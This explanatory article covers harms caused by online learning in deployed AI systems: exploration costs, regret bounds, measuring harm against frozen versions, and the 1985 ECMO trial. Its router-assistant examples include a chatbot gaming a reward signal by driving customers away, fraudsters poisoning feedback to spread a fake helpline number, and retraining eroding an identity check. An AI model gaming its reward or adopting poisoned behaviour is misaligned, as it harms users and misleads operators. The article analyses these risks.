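# Harms incurred during online learning in deployed AI systems

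## What is online learning in a deployed system, and which harms come from it?

Online learning in a deployed AI system means updating the system's behaviour using data it gathers while serving users. Updates may happen after each interaction or in batches hours or days apart. Many recommendation and advertising systems work this way, and some programming and office tools now do too. While such a system adapts, some users may get worse service than they would have from a version that had stopped learning.

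The usual alternative to online learning is a frozen model. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in a network influences the others. Training adjusts these weights. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, developers of the most advanced models stop adjusting the weights at release, so a user's praise for a good answer doesn't change them. The developer may still keep the conversation and train a later version on it.

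A practical advantage of freezing a model's weights is that the results of tests run before release still apply to the model in use. A system that learns in use drifts away from the version that passed the tests. Some technical alignment work also assumes frozen weights, according to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to do in a given situation. A news site's policy, for example, might choose which headline to show a particular reader at a particular hour. The *reward signal* is the number the system is trained to increase, such as clicks, thumbs-up or accepted edits. It stands in for what the operator wants, which is usually harder to measure. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on the evidence so far, while *exploration* means choosing an option that currently looks worse, partly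 to learn how good it is. A system that only exploits can settle early on a mediocre option and never collect the data that would reveal a better one. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) attributes this weakness to several popular recommender designs.

### From every click to every week

The simplest model of online learning is the *bandit*, in which the system repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's result. The textbook version updates after every click. Suppose a shop has three banners and tracks the click rate of each. Nine times in ten it shows the banner with the highest rate, and otherwise it shows one of the other two. Banner B has 40 clicks from 1,000 showings, a rate of 4.00%. A visitor sees B and clicks, and the estimated rate rises to 4.10% before the next visitor arrives. The shop doesn't learn whether that visitor would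 have clicked on A.

Most bandits in commercial use are "contextual", meaning that they also take account of the user or the moment. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes one that selects and orders the blocks of recommendations on an online shop's pages. Spotify has used another since March 2025 to set the mix of content types in its recommendations, according to *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025). Ready-made contextual bandits have become harder to rent. Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions* gave 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for its cloud service.

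Large products often train on batches of data instead of updating after every click. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender whose serving machines receive an updated model every 10 minutes. The median delay between a user's action and the arrival of a model trained on it is 45 minutes. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, continually trains its live-stream advertising model on small batches of fresh feedback and periodically copies the new weights to the serving system; *TAGR* (2026) puts the audience at more than 400 million people a day. Other systems work more slowly, such as the recommender in the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), whose developers build new training data from user logs once a day.

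Language models can be retrained on a similar schedule. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, releases a model retrained on users' reactions as often as every five hours.

The startup Trajectory also sells a system for slower, periodic updates. Customers connect an open-source model to their own applications, collect data on how well it performs there, and retrain it on the results. MediaPost, a trade publication, reported that Trajectory retrains models weekly and aims to update them hourly or at every interaction. According to Inc. Russia, the platform is now open to the public, and its customers include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses it to train models for contract analysis.

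Stored memory changes a system's behaviour without changing its weights. Transformer gives the example of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which saves information from chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file. If the notes record that a user likes short answers, next week's answers will be shorter. This counts as online learning here because the definition is based on behaviour, regardless of where the change is stored. This kind of learning can also fail in familiar ways, such as forgetting. In an experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere kept the weights of a small open model fixed and let an algorithm rewrite its instructions. Performance on finance questions rose by almost 40%, then fell almost to its original level after the algorithm moved on to biology.

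So all four schemes are in commercial use in late 2026, but general-purpose chatbots whose weights change routinely as people talk to them are still at the research stage. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how far that research has progressed. Its method collects transcripts of a model at work, has the model write down lessons from them, and then trains it to act as it would with those lessons in its prompt. The updated model goes back into service and the cycle repeats. Performance rose from round to round, but the method was tested on two text-based puzzle games, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The games also had no users who might give up in annoyance or falsely say they were satisfied.

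Gradient Flow's commentary *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes the delay in adopting online learning to trust as much as tooling. Before teams let a live model change itself, they need to know how to handle problems such as forgetting, poisoned data and rollback. Gradient Flow guesses that learning that updates a model's weights will be adopted first in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback. That fits the record so far, since clicks and accepted edits provide clear and plentiful feedback.

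### The test: had it stopped learning

Many AI systems serve people badly without learning anything. To identify the harm that learning causes, we can ask whether a user would have been better served if the system had stopped learning earlier.

Determining whether learning harmed a user requires comparing the live system, as it was when it served the user, with a frozen version from some earlier date. The frozen version has both updates and exploration switched off and faces the same user with the same problem. Q(live) is the quality of service the user got, and Q(frozen) is the quality the frozen version would have delivered. If Q(frozen) − Q(live) is positive, learning reduced the quality of this user's service by that amount. If it is zero, any harm has another cause, and if it is negative, the user gained from learning.

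A claim of harm has to name the earlier version used for comparison, because a customer in June may do worse than she would have with May's version but better than with January's. This test compares her outcome with that frozen version's, even if that version was poor, whereas regret measures the total shortfall between what users received and what the best available option would have given them. Even if the test shows that learning harmed one user, the operator may have been right to let it continue, since the data from her interaction may have spared a thousand later customers the same trouble.

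Nobody can serve the same person twice at the same moment, so for any single user Q(frozen) is nearly always an inference.

### Four routes to harm

In a hypothetical case, a maker of home routers puts a support assistant on its website in January and lets it learn from customers. From the first day, the assistant tells owners of refurbished routers that they have 30 days to return them, when the real limit is 14. In April a customer relies on this and loses his refund. The January version would have told him the same thing, so a flaw present at release caused the harm, not online learning.

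Online learning can be responsible for only part of a fault. Suppose the January version of the assistant gave the wrong limit in one answer out of ten, and customers gave those answers more thumbs-up because they liked the longer limit. If the assistant gives the wrong limit in five answers out of ten by April, learning accounts for four of those five.

**Trying untested options.** For a slow connection, the assistant normally recommends restarting the router. One evening its exploration rule selects a factory reset instead, because the system has little data on how well that works. The reset erases the customer's network settings and takes up most of her evening. This harm comes from the system's attempt to gather information. No update has gone wrong, and the weights may be unchanged since that morning.

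**Learning from misleading feedback.** Suppose the operator of a customer service chatbot counts a problem as solved if the customer does not write again within a day. Customers who give up also stop writing, so training favours any reply that ends the conversation, including curt ones that drive people away. The score then rises even though the service is getting worse. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward signal through behaviour its designers did not want.

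**Losing earlier abilities or safeguards.** In March the company launches a new router, and most chats are now about it. Retraining on those chats changes the same weights that held the advice for older routers, and their owners start getting wrong instructions. Retraining can also weaken a safeguard. January's version always asked for proof of identity before changing the email address on an account, but by the end of March the assistant sometimes doesn't ask. Researchers call the sudden loss of old knowledge during new training *catastrophic forgetting*. According to Transformer, it was first observed more than 35 years ago, in very small networks.

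**Being taught by hostile users.** Fraudsters open several hundred accounts, paste a fake helpline number into their chats and give top ratings to any reply that repeats it. The assistant begins offering the number to everyone. This differs from ordinary misleading feedback because the fraudsters intend to change what the assistant says, whereas the customers who gave up in silence did not. Transformer considers it a good thing that today's chatbots have frozen weights, because bad actors could easily turn a model racist if it updated every time it got feedback.

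### Standing still can also harm

In May the router company issues new firmware that moves the settings menu. The January version of the assistant would send every customer to a page that no longer exists, while the version that kept learning learns the new location from the first few dozen complaints. Customers after that would have been worse off if the learning had stopped earlier, so the test gives the opposite result for them.

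Facts can go out of date within months. To study changing facts, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and updates each model with 500 changed facts. It calls a failure to overwrite an outdated belief "catastrophic memorizing", the opposite of forgetting.

A model that predicts when factory machines need maintenance also has to learn each new product configuration without losing what it learned about the ones still in production. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years. Methods built for this purpose cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Those alternatives included ordinary fine-tuning and online learning methods, so the figure mostly compares better and worse ways of learning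 and does not measure the cost of leaving a deployed model unchanged.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes a case with higher stakes, IBM's Watson tool for cancer care, which could not adapt to new clinical situations. When a new drug led to revised guidelines for lung cancer, the evidence behind its approval included only four lung cancer patients, too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe see a risk of lower-quality care, but they report that the programme ended without any physician being confident enough to use the tool on actual patients, so the case is evidence of a risk rather than of actual harm.

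### Where the idea comes from

Researchers use the term *safe exploration* for exploration designed to limit such harm during learning, not only in the finished policy. It is unclear who coined the term, but it was in use by 2014, when Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda published an overview of safe exploration techniques for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

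*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) brought the term "safe exploration" to a wider audience, listing it with reward hacking among five problems behind accidents in machine learning. *Social Impact*, a textbook page on artint.info, explains it with a robot that delivers coffee. The best way to deliver coffee may be safe, but a robot still looking for it might throw the coffee or hit someone before it receives the negative reward that teaches it not to.

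In the same year, Bird, Barocas and colleagues moved the discussion from robots to the public in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, a paper on *autonomous experimentation*, in which systems run experiments on users by themselves. They noted that websites had experimented on their users for years and that Facebook had drawn controversy for it. They thought the risks of letting autonomous systems run these experiments had received too little attention, and they considered the question urgent because the same techniques could soon be used in transport and healthcare.

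Raji and Dobbe later broadened safe exploration to cover any "undesirable behaviour or harm arising from the learning process of an algorithm", including the collection of training data. Their main example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while the company was gathering data to develop its driving software. Although the learning programme put the car on that road, the case does not seem to meet the narrower test used here, because the error was already in the software. The software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and nothing in their account suggests that an earlier version, or the same version with learning switched off, would have identified her.

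## Why does a system that learns from users have to serve some of them worse?

A bandit gets feedback only on the option it picks, so it can learn how well an option works only by giving it to someone. Suppose the router company's assistant has two sets of instructions for restoring a dropped connection, and a million users will ask for help. Instructions A work for 90% of users and instructions B for 80%, but the assistant starts with no data on either. To learn that B is worse, it has to give B to some users, who would have had a better chance with A.

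*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes this as a conflict between collecting informative data and earning high reward. A weather forecaster doesn't face this conflict, because tomorrow's weather shows how accurate every possible forecast would have been.

Regret puts a number on the shortfall. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it after T users as:

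R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ* is the average result of the best option, a₁ is the option the first user got, and μ(a₁) is that option's average result. If everyone gets A, regret is zero, even though about 100,000 of the million users still fail to reconnect. Each user who gets B instead adds 0.1 to regret. Expected regret in this example is therefore the expected number of extra failures, which is one tenth of the number of users who get B.

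### Exploring too little or too much

Researchers call a system *greedy* if it only exploits. Suppose the assistant tries each set of instructions once and is greedy from then on. A has a 10% chance of failing its first user and B has an 80% chance of succeeding with its first, so both happen 8% of the time. A's observed success rate is then 0%, and B's can never fall that low because it already includes a success. Everyone else therefore gets B, and about 100,000 more of them fail than would have with A. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) says that a greedy system's regret generally grows in proportion to the number of users because of this kind of early bad luck.

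The greedy assistant often settles on A by luck. But an 8% chance of losing 100,000 users is an average loss of 8,000 users, before counting the other ways it can get stuck on B.

Exploring at random on 10% of traffic prevents the lock-in. Of the 100,000 users in that 10%, half get B, which causes about 5,000 extra failures. Most of these are avoidable, since the assistant keeps testing B long after it is clear that B is worse. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) points out that regret grows linearly under any constant exploration rate. If the rate shrinks at the right speed, regret can grow only logarithmically with the number of users, but choosing that speed requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the options.

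### The Lai-Robbins bound

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on how often a good learner must choose a worse option. In the form given by *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), and with this example's labels, it reads:

E[N_B(T)] ≥ (1 / KL(B, A) + o(1)) × ln T

T is the number of users and ln T is its natural logarithm. N_B(T) is the number of those users who get B, and E means the average over many repetitions of the whole process. The term o(1) is a correction that shrinks to zero as T grows. KL(B, A) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average result from B provides that B is not as good as A. When results are simply success or failure, with success rates p for B and q for A, the formula is:

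KL(B, A) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, this comes to 0.0444. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and dividing it by 0.0444 gives about 310 showings of B. About 62 of those 310 users fail to reconnect, compared with 31 if they had been shown A, so showing them B leads to about 31 more failures.

The bound covers only learners that do well on every problem. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) defines doing well to mean that the expected number of users who get any given worse option grows more slowly than every positive power of T. An assistant that always sends A has no regret in this example, but it fails the condition because every user would get the worse option if B were better.

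The same condition explains why the bound holds. Imagine a second company where A also works for 90% of users but B works for slightly more than 90%. The assistant can't tell at first which company it is working for. If it drops B too easily, it will do badly at the second company, so it needs strong evidence that it is at the first before it stops showing B. With a million users, it needs odds of roughly a million to one. The natural logarithm of those odds is 13.8, and each showing of B adds 0.0444 on average toward that total.

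Options that are close in quality take longer to tell apart. If B worked for 89% of users, the leading term would rise to about 25,600 showings. Each showing would do less damage, and the total would be about 256 extra failures.

The bound is asymptotic. It describes what happens as the number of users grows without limit, so these figures are not forecasts, and the correction term can matter a great deal when the number of users is limited. Garivier and colleagues simulated a good algorithm on six options with success rates between 0.5% and 5%. Its regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed below the supposed minimum unless the number of users was extremely large. They describe an initial phase in which the system chooses almost evenly among the options, a transition in which differences become visible, and a final phase, which many applications may never reach, in which regret grows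 logarithmically.

A different result holds whenever the number of users, T, is at least the number of options, K. For every learning strategy, there is some problem on which expected regret is at least √(KT)/20. With two options and a million users, that is about 70 extra failures. The difficult cases are pairs of options with almost equal success rates.

### How three standard algorithms choose

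*Explore-then-commit* runs a trial and then stops exploring. The company sends A to 1,000 users and B to another 1,000, compares the success rates, and sends the winner to everyone else. The trial causes about 100 extra failures, and the chance that it picks the worse option is less than one in a billion. Only the first 2,000 users risk getting the worse option, unless the trial picks it, in which case everyone afterwards gets it too.

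The trial works this well only because the gap is large. If B worked for 89% of users, the same trial would pick B about 23% of the time, and each mistake would cause about 10,000 extra failures. A company that doesn't know the gap has to run a longer trial. Slivkins's formula for the worst case, T^(2/3) × (ln T)^(1/3), suggests about 24,000 users per option, or 2,400 extra failures in the original example. Even with a well-chosen trial length, worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3), while the best achievable rate is T^(1/2), according to *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025).

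*Upper confidence bound* algorithms adjust their exploration to the results as they come in. The textbook version, UCB1, tries each option once. Before each later choice, it calculates a score for every option:

score = average result so far + √(2 ln T / n)

Here n is the number of times the system has chosen that option. The system picks the option with the highest score, observes the result and recalculates the scores. An option can score highly because it has done well or because the system has little data on it, and the allowance for missing data shrinks as n grows.

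If both averages stay close to the true rates, UCB1 shows B to about 300 of the first 1,000 users, 1,100 of the first 10,000 and 2,500 of the whole million. This causes about 250 extra failures, nearly half of them among the first 1% of users. UCB1 uses more showings than the Lai-Robbins figure partly because its allowance has to work for any reward between 0 and 1. A later version, KL-UCB, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to set a tighter allowance and matches the Lai-Robbins bound as T grows.

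*Thompson sampling* goes back to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson, with medical trials as a major motivation. The system keeps a probability distribution for each option's success rate, wide at first and narrower as results come in. For each user, it draws one possible rate at random from each distribution and picks the option with the higher draw. It then updates that option's distribution with the result.

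Suppose the assistant starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After ten users per option, with nine successes for A and eight for B, the next user has about a 29% chance of getting B. After 100 users per option, with 90 and 80 successes, the chance is about 2.5%. The assistant gradually stops giving users B, without a fixed end to the trial, and chance decides which later users still get it.

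UCB1 and Thompson sampling both have worst-case regret that grows roughly as √(KT ln T), which is close to the best possible, according to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). Random exploration does worse because it doesn't focus its tests on options that might still be best. But none of these algorithms limits how far service may fall below what users had before. Limiting that drop requires a different kind of algorithm.

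### Learning without deliberate exploration

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. A greedy system does not deliberately impose this burden, and this matters most where testing an apparently worse option could be unethical, as in medicine.

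Greedy learning can work when users differ in ways the system can observe. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a system that sees a list of features for each user, such as age or past purchases, and predicts how well each option will work for that person. The greedy rule picks the option with the better prediction. They prove that its regret grows only with the logarithm of T under these conditions:

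- There are two options.
- Users arrive independently from a population that doesn't change, and their features stay within fixed limits.
- Each option's expected result is a linear function of the features. A similar result holds for some standard nonlinear models.
- Not too many users are near the point where the two options are equally good. Without this "margin condition", greedy learning can still succeed, but more slowly.
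- The users' features satisfy "covariate diversity".

Covariate diversity is the demanding condition. Let X be the vector of a user's features. For every direction u, if XXᵀ is set to zero for users with Xᵀu < 0 and then averaged over the whole population, the smallest eigenvalue of the result must exceed a fixed positive number. This means that however the system's current estimates divide users between the two options, each option must receive a minimum share of users, and the users in each group must vary in every combination of features. Even a system with badly wrong estimates then keeps trying both options on varied people, and the results correct its estimates.

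The million router users don't meet this condition, because they are all alike in the example. Sorting them into groups wouldn't help if the assistant learned about each group independently, since it could get stuck on B within each one. As Raghavan and colleagues note, the assumptions also imply that each option is best for a constant fraction of users. That is plausible for news or music, where tastes differ, but much less so when one repair or treatment is better for nearly everyone.

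Raghavan and colleagues use a different model, in which diversity comes from small random variations in the features. With this diversity, greedy learning with batched updates comes close to the lowest regret any algorithm could achieve on the same problem, averaged over the uncertainty about how features affect results. They also found that, without enough diversity, exploration can leave a minority group worse off than it would be without the majority.

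Experiments suggest that favourable conditions are fairly common. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) turned ordinary classification datasets into bandit problems by hiding the result of every choice except the one the algorithm made. Greedy learning came a close second overall, and Bastani and colleagues report that it beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of the 524 datasets. It explored too little on some of the others. These were simulations on recorded data, so we can't infer from the count how many live services would meet the conditions.

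The theoretical results for greedy learning are worse when the system knows nothing about individual users. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that greedy learning commonly fails in bandits without user features, while both success and failure are common in contextual bandits. Greedy learning succeeds only on problems that are easy for any reasonable algorithm.

An operator usually can't check the conditions in advance. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose *Greedy-First*, which starts greedy and keeps testing whether the data for each option is varied enough. If the data for an option isn't varied enough, the system switches to a standard exploring algorithm. The operator could also drop the option at that point instead of testing it on more people.

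### When the best option keeps changing

The calculations so far assume that A and B keep the same success rates. Suppose a firmware update halfway through the million users raises B's rate from 80% to 95%, while A stays at 90%. A company that ran its trial at the start and committed to A never finds out, and about 25,000 more users fail in the second half than would have with B.

Algorithms that explore less over time also collect little new evidence about B. By the halfway point, UCB1 gives B to only about one user in 3,000. Random exploration on 10% of traffic still gives B to 5% of users, so it looks less wasteful here.

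But continued exploration helps only if the system also discounts old results. By the halfway point, the randomly exploring assistant has about 25,000 results for B, averaging 80%. If it averages B's entire record, B needs another 50,000 results at the new rate to overtake A. At 5% of traffic, that would take a million more users, and only half a million are left. If the assistant instead averages only the latest 1,000 results for each option, B overtakes A after roughly 13,000 users. However, estimates based on fewer results are noisier, so the assistant would struggle to tell apart options that are close in quality.

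When rates can change, regret also depends on the benchmark. B would average 87.5% over the whole million, so A is still the best single option, and a company that always sends A has zero regret against that benchmark. Its regret is 25,000 when measured against the best option at each moment.

Guarantees against this moving benchmark require some limit on how the rates change. Slivkins lists models in which rates move only slightly between rounds, change only a few times, change by a limited total amount, or follow a random process. The faster rates can change, the more often a system has to retest options it has already rejected, so some users keep being served worse for as long as the system runs. But change can occasionally reduce the need for deliberate tests. Bastani and colleagues cite work on pricing in which shifts in demand gave a greedy seller enough natural variation to learn from.

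## How can the harm done by learning be measured?

Suppose the router company tries two learning systems, X and Y, on 10,000 customers each, at 1,000 customers a week for ten weeks. Its baseline policy, the acceptable policy it can return to, is January's assistant, which restores 80% of dropped connections. Over the ten weeks both learning systems restore 82%. They have the same average reward and both beat the baseline, but these invented figures show how else they could differ:

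| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 82% | 82% |
| Largest running shortfall against the baseline | 0 connections | 400 connections |
| Constraint cost (hours offline after factory resets) | 150 | 80 |
| Violations (customers offline for more than an hour) | 0 | 40 |
| Probability of at least one serious event | 10% | 63% |
| Loss among owners of refurbished routers | 300 connections | 50 connections |

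X restores 82% of connections every week. Y restores only 60% in each of its first two weeks, while it tries bad options, and 87.5% in each of the other eight. After two weeks Y is 400 connections behind the baseline, but by week ten it is 200 ahead, the same as X. The final total therefore doesn't show the early harm. A test of the finished policies wouldn't show it either, and Y would win by 87.5% to 82%. To see this harm, the company has to record the shortfall during learning. Even then, bad service can look acceptable when compared with a poor baseline. Measuring regret, the shortfall from the best available option, would reveal it, but the company usually doesn't know how well that option would have done.

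Constraint cost is a count or sum of unwanted events, tracked separately from reward and kept under a limit. Here it is the time customers spend offline after a factory reset. X resets 300 routers, which are each offline for half an hour, and Y resets 40, which are each offline for two hours. X has the higher total, 150 hours to Y's 80, but if the limit is one hour per customer, only Y violates it. The total doesn't show how concentrated the harm is. The number of violations shows this in part, but it depends on where the company sets the limit, and it counts a 61-minute outage the same as a week-long one.

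Some events, such as cutting off a medical alarm that relies on the router, are so bad that one is too many, so one measure of harm is the probability of at least one such event. If each interaction independently has probability p of causing one, the probability of at least one in n interactions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes that p is 1 in 100,000 for X and 1 in 10,000 for Y. This measure doesn't distinguish one event from twenty, and it approaches 100% for any system with a nonzero p and enough users.

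The last row covers 1,000 owners of refurbished routers in each trial. The baseline would restore 800 of their connections, while X restores 500 and Y restores 750. Gains for everyone else hide this loss in the average. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, measure regret for each group by adding up the shortfall over that group's users only:

R_g(T) = E[sum of (μ(best option for user t) − μ(option user t got)) over the users t in group g]

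In the simplest example, group A can use options 1 and 2, and group B can use options 1 and 3. Option 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but the system has to test it to find that out. If the success rates of options 1, 2 and 3 are 70%, 80% and 90% respectively, each test of option 1 lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points for someone in group A and by 20 for someone in group B. The policy with the lowest total regret therefore runs all these tests on group A, and group B benefits from the results without bearing any of the loss. The company can detect this only if it records which group each user belongs to.

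### Comparing with users of a frozen version

The table's baseline results are assumed, but a company can estimate them with a frozen comparison group, a random sample of users who get a version that doesn't learn. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 customers get the assistant as it was in January and the rest get the live one. An internet outage would affect both groups about equally, so a difference in their results comes from learning or chance. If the frozen version restores 80% of connections and the live one 78%, learning has reduced restored connections by about two per hundred customers, give or take 1.1 at 95% confidence.

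This is an average, so it doesn't show which customers did worse. It also combines the harm from exploration with the harm from bad updates. A third group, using the latest policy with exploration switched off, would separate the two.

The comparison can be misleading when the groups share content. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms, where exploration meant reserving slots for new and little-watched videos. Users who get these slots may enjoy the videos less, but any good ones they discover can then reach everybody, including the comparison group. An ordinary test counts any lost enjoyment but misses the benefit that both groups share, so exploration looks more harmful than it is.

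Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explore 5% of the videos. With this design, they measured a gain that an ordinary test would have missed. Exploration led to 58.5% more videos drawing more than 1,000 positive interactions in a week, counting only interactions after a video had left the exploration slots.

Shared data can also hide harm. If the live assistant saves a fake helpline number to a help page that both versions consult, customers in both groups get the number, so the measured effect of learning is zero.

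Delays also distort the comparison. Engagement can fall as soon as exploration starts, while the benefits take much longer to appear, so a short test may record only the loss. Some harms also appear late. A customer who is told the wrong return limit discovers the mistake only when he tries to return his router, perhaps after the test has ended. A longer test would catch this, but the frozen version becomes more outdated in the meantime. By May, the assistant frozen in January is sending people to a settings page that no longer exists, so the live version may look good in comparison even if April's update made it worse. Replacing the frozen version every month would help isolate the effects of the latest changes but would miss harm that had built up earlier.

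These methods don't help if the recorded signal doesn't measure the harm. If a chatbot's score counts customers' silence as success, for example, the learning version can outscore the frozen one by driving more customers away. Su and colleagues counted satisfied daily users instead of only clicks, but they relied on predictions of how users would answer a satisfaction survey, and those predictions could be wrong.

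Records can also be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that can override a self-driving car's plans. Such software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They find that if the log records failures but not their kind, safety claims can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A safe outcome after braking also doesn't show that the car needed to brake, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention.

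### How many clean interactions are enough?

A frozen group of 5,000 interactions is too small to measure the rate of an event that happens once in 10,000 interactions, because about six in ten such groups would contain no events.

When there are no events to compare, the company can still put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent interactions without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

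(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Drug-safety specialists call this the "rule of three" and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 interactions with no events, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. A single event among the 30,000 would raise the 95% upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 6,300. Even a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would mean almost 100 events among a million users.

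*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no adverse events were detected, without considering how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If the router company's monitoring catches only half of all serious events, the company needs 60,000 clean interactions instead of 30,000. The interactions also have to be independent. Fifty messages from one customer about one fault provide much less evidence than fifty messages from different customers. An assessor can't be completely certain of independence, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) points out.

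### Why updates weaken old evidence

The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same, but an update can change it. Suppose the company updates its assistant every day, after 10,000 interactions, and three versions in a row have no recorded events. Their 30,000 interactions limit only the average rate across the three versions. Even if the first two were harmless, the third could cause an event in 3 of every 10,000 interactions and still have a 5% chance of a day without one. The company can therefore claim only that the current version's rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

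Faster updates make this worse. A company that releases a new model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would need 6,000 clean interactions an hour to show that each version's rate was below 1 in 10,000 before replacing it.

Evidence from before an update still has some value if the operator can justify an assumption about the update. Salako and Muhammad cite work that uses a self-driving car's record before a change to argue that it is safe afterwards, assuming that the change was an improvement. In this method, called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and accepts the least favourable conclusion consistent with them (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). Assuming improvement may be reasonable for a bug fix that engineers have checked, but it is harder to defend for an automatic update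 from user feedback, when the company is trying to find out whether the update made things worse.

### The 1985 ECMO trial

The allocation that harms the fewest people can also leave too little data to measure the harm. This problem arose in a small trial at the University of Michigan, reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985). The trial tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body while the lungs rest, on newborns whose lungs were failing. The researchers estimated that these infants had at least an 80% chance of dying under conventional treatment. They expected ECMO to save most of them and were reluctant to withhold it from half.

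The statisticians chose a design called "randomized play-the-winner", which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each infant, they draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add a ball for the other one. The draws stop once they have added ten balls of one kind.

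The first infant got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight draws all selected ECMO, and all eight infants survived. The draws then stopped, and two more infants got ECMO and survived. In total, all 11 infants on ECMO survived, and the one on conventional treatment died.

If ECMO was better, this allocation was very good for the infants, since all but one of the 12 received it. But the allocation provided almost no information about conventional treatment, which only one infant received. Critics also noted that this infant was the sickest in the trial (Ware, 1989, *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*).

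Bartlett and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". They relied partly on other infants who met the same criteria before, during and after the trial. With those from the two years up to November 1984 included, all 19 infants on ECMO survived and all five without it died. But the additional infants had not been randomly assigned to a treatment. The researchers conceded that starting with two or three balls of each kind would have been better, because more infants would probably have received conventional treatment.

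The definition of survival, leaving hospital alive, also missed later deaths. Three of the 11 ECMO survivors died after discharge. Two had been born with other serious conditions, and the third had bled in the brain while on ECMO and died at 18 months.

Statisticians disagreed about how strong the evidence from the 12 infants was. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatments were equally good, and researchers often require it to be below 0.05. *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials* (Begg, 1990) lists five p-values for the same data: 0.001, 0.051, 0.083, 0.28 and 0.62. The 0.083 is 1 in 12, the probability that the one infant who died would be the one on conventional treatment. The two highest values come from analyses that take the urn into account.

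The disagreement remains in a Bayesian analysis. In *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, Pawel and Held (2025) calculate a 99% probability that ECMO was better if the analyst starts out sure that the treatments differ, and 86% if the analyst starts with a 50% chance that they are equally good.

Ware and his colleagues in Boston decided that the data didn't justify routine use of ECMO and ran another trial. They split infants roughly equally between the treatments until four had died on one of them. All nine infants on ECMO survived, compared with six of ten on conventional treatment. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived. The trial gave better evidence, but four infants died on conventional treatment, compared with one in Michigan.

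The Boston trial also shows that old records can be a misleading baseline. At its two hospitals, 11 of 13 similar infants (85%) had died in 1982 and 1983, but only 40% of the infants on conventional treatment died in the trial. A smaller trial would have to rely more on such records. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) proposes a design that would stop after a median of two infants per treatment, with an 83% chance of declaring ECMO superior if survival were 80% with it and 20% without. The design initially assumes that about 20% of infants survive conventional treatment, a third of the rate in the Boston trial.

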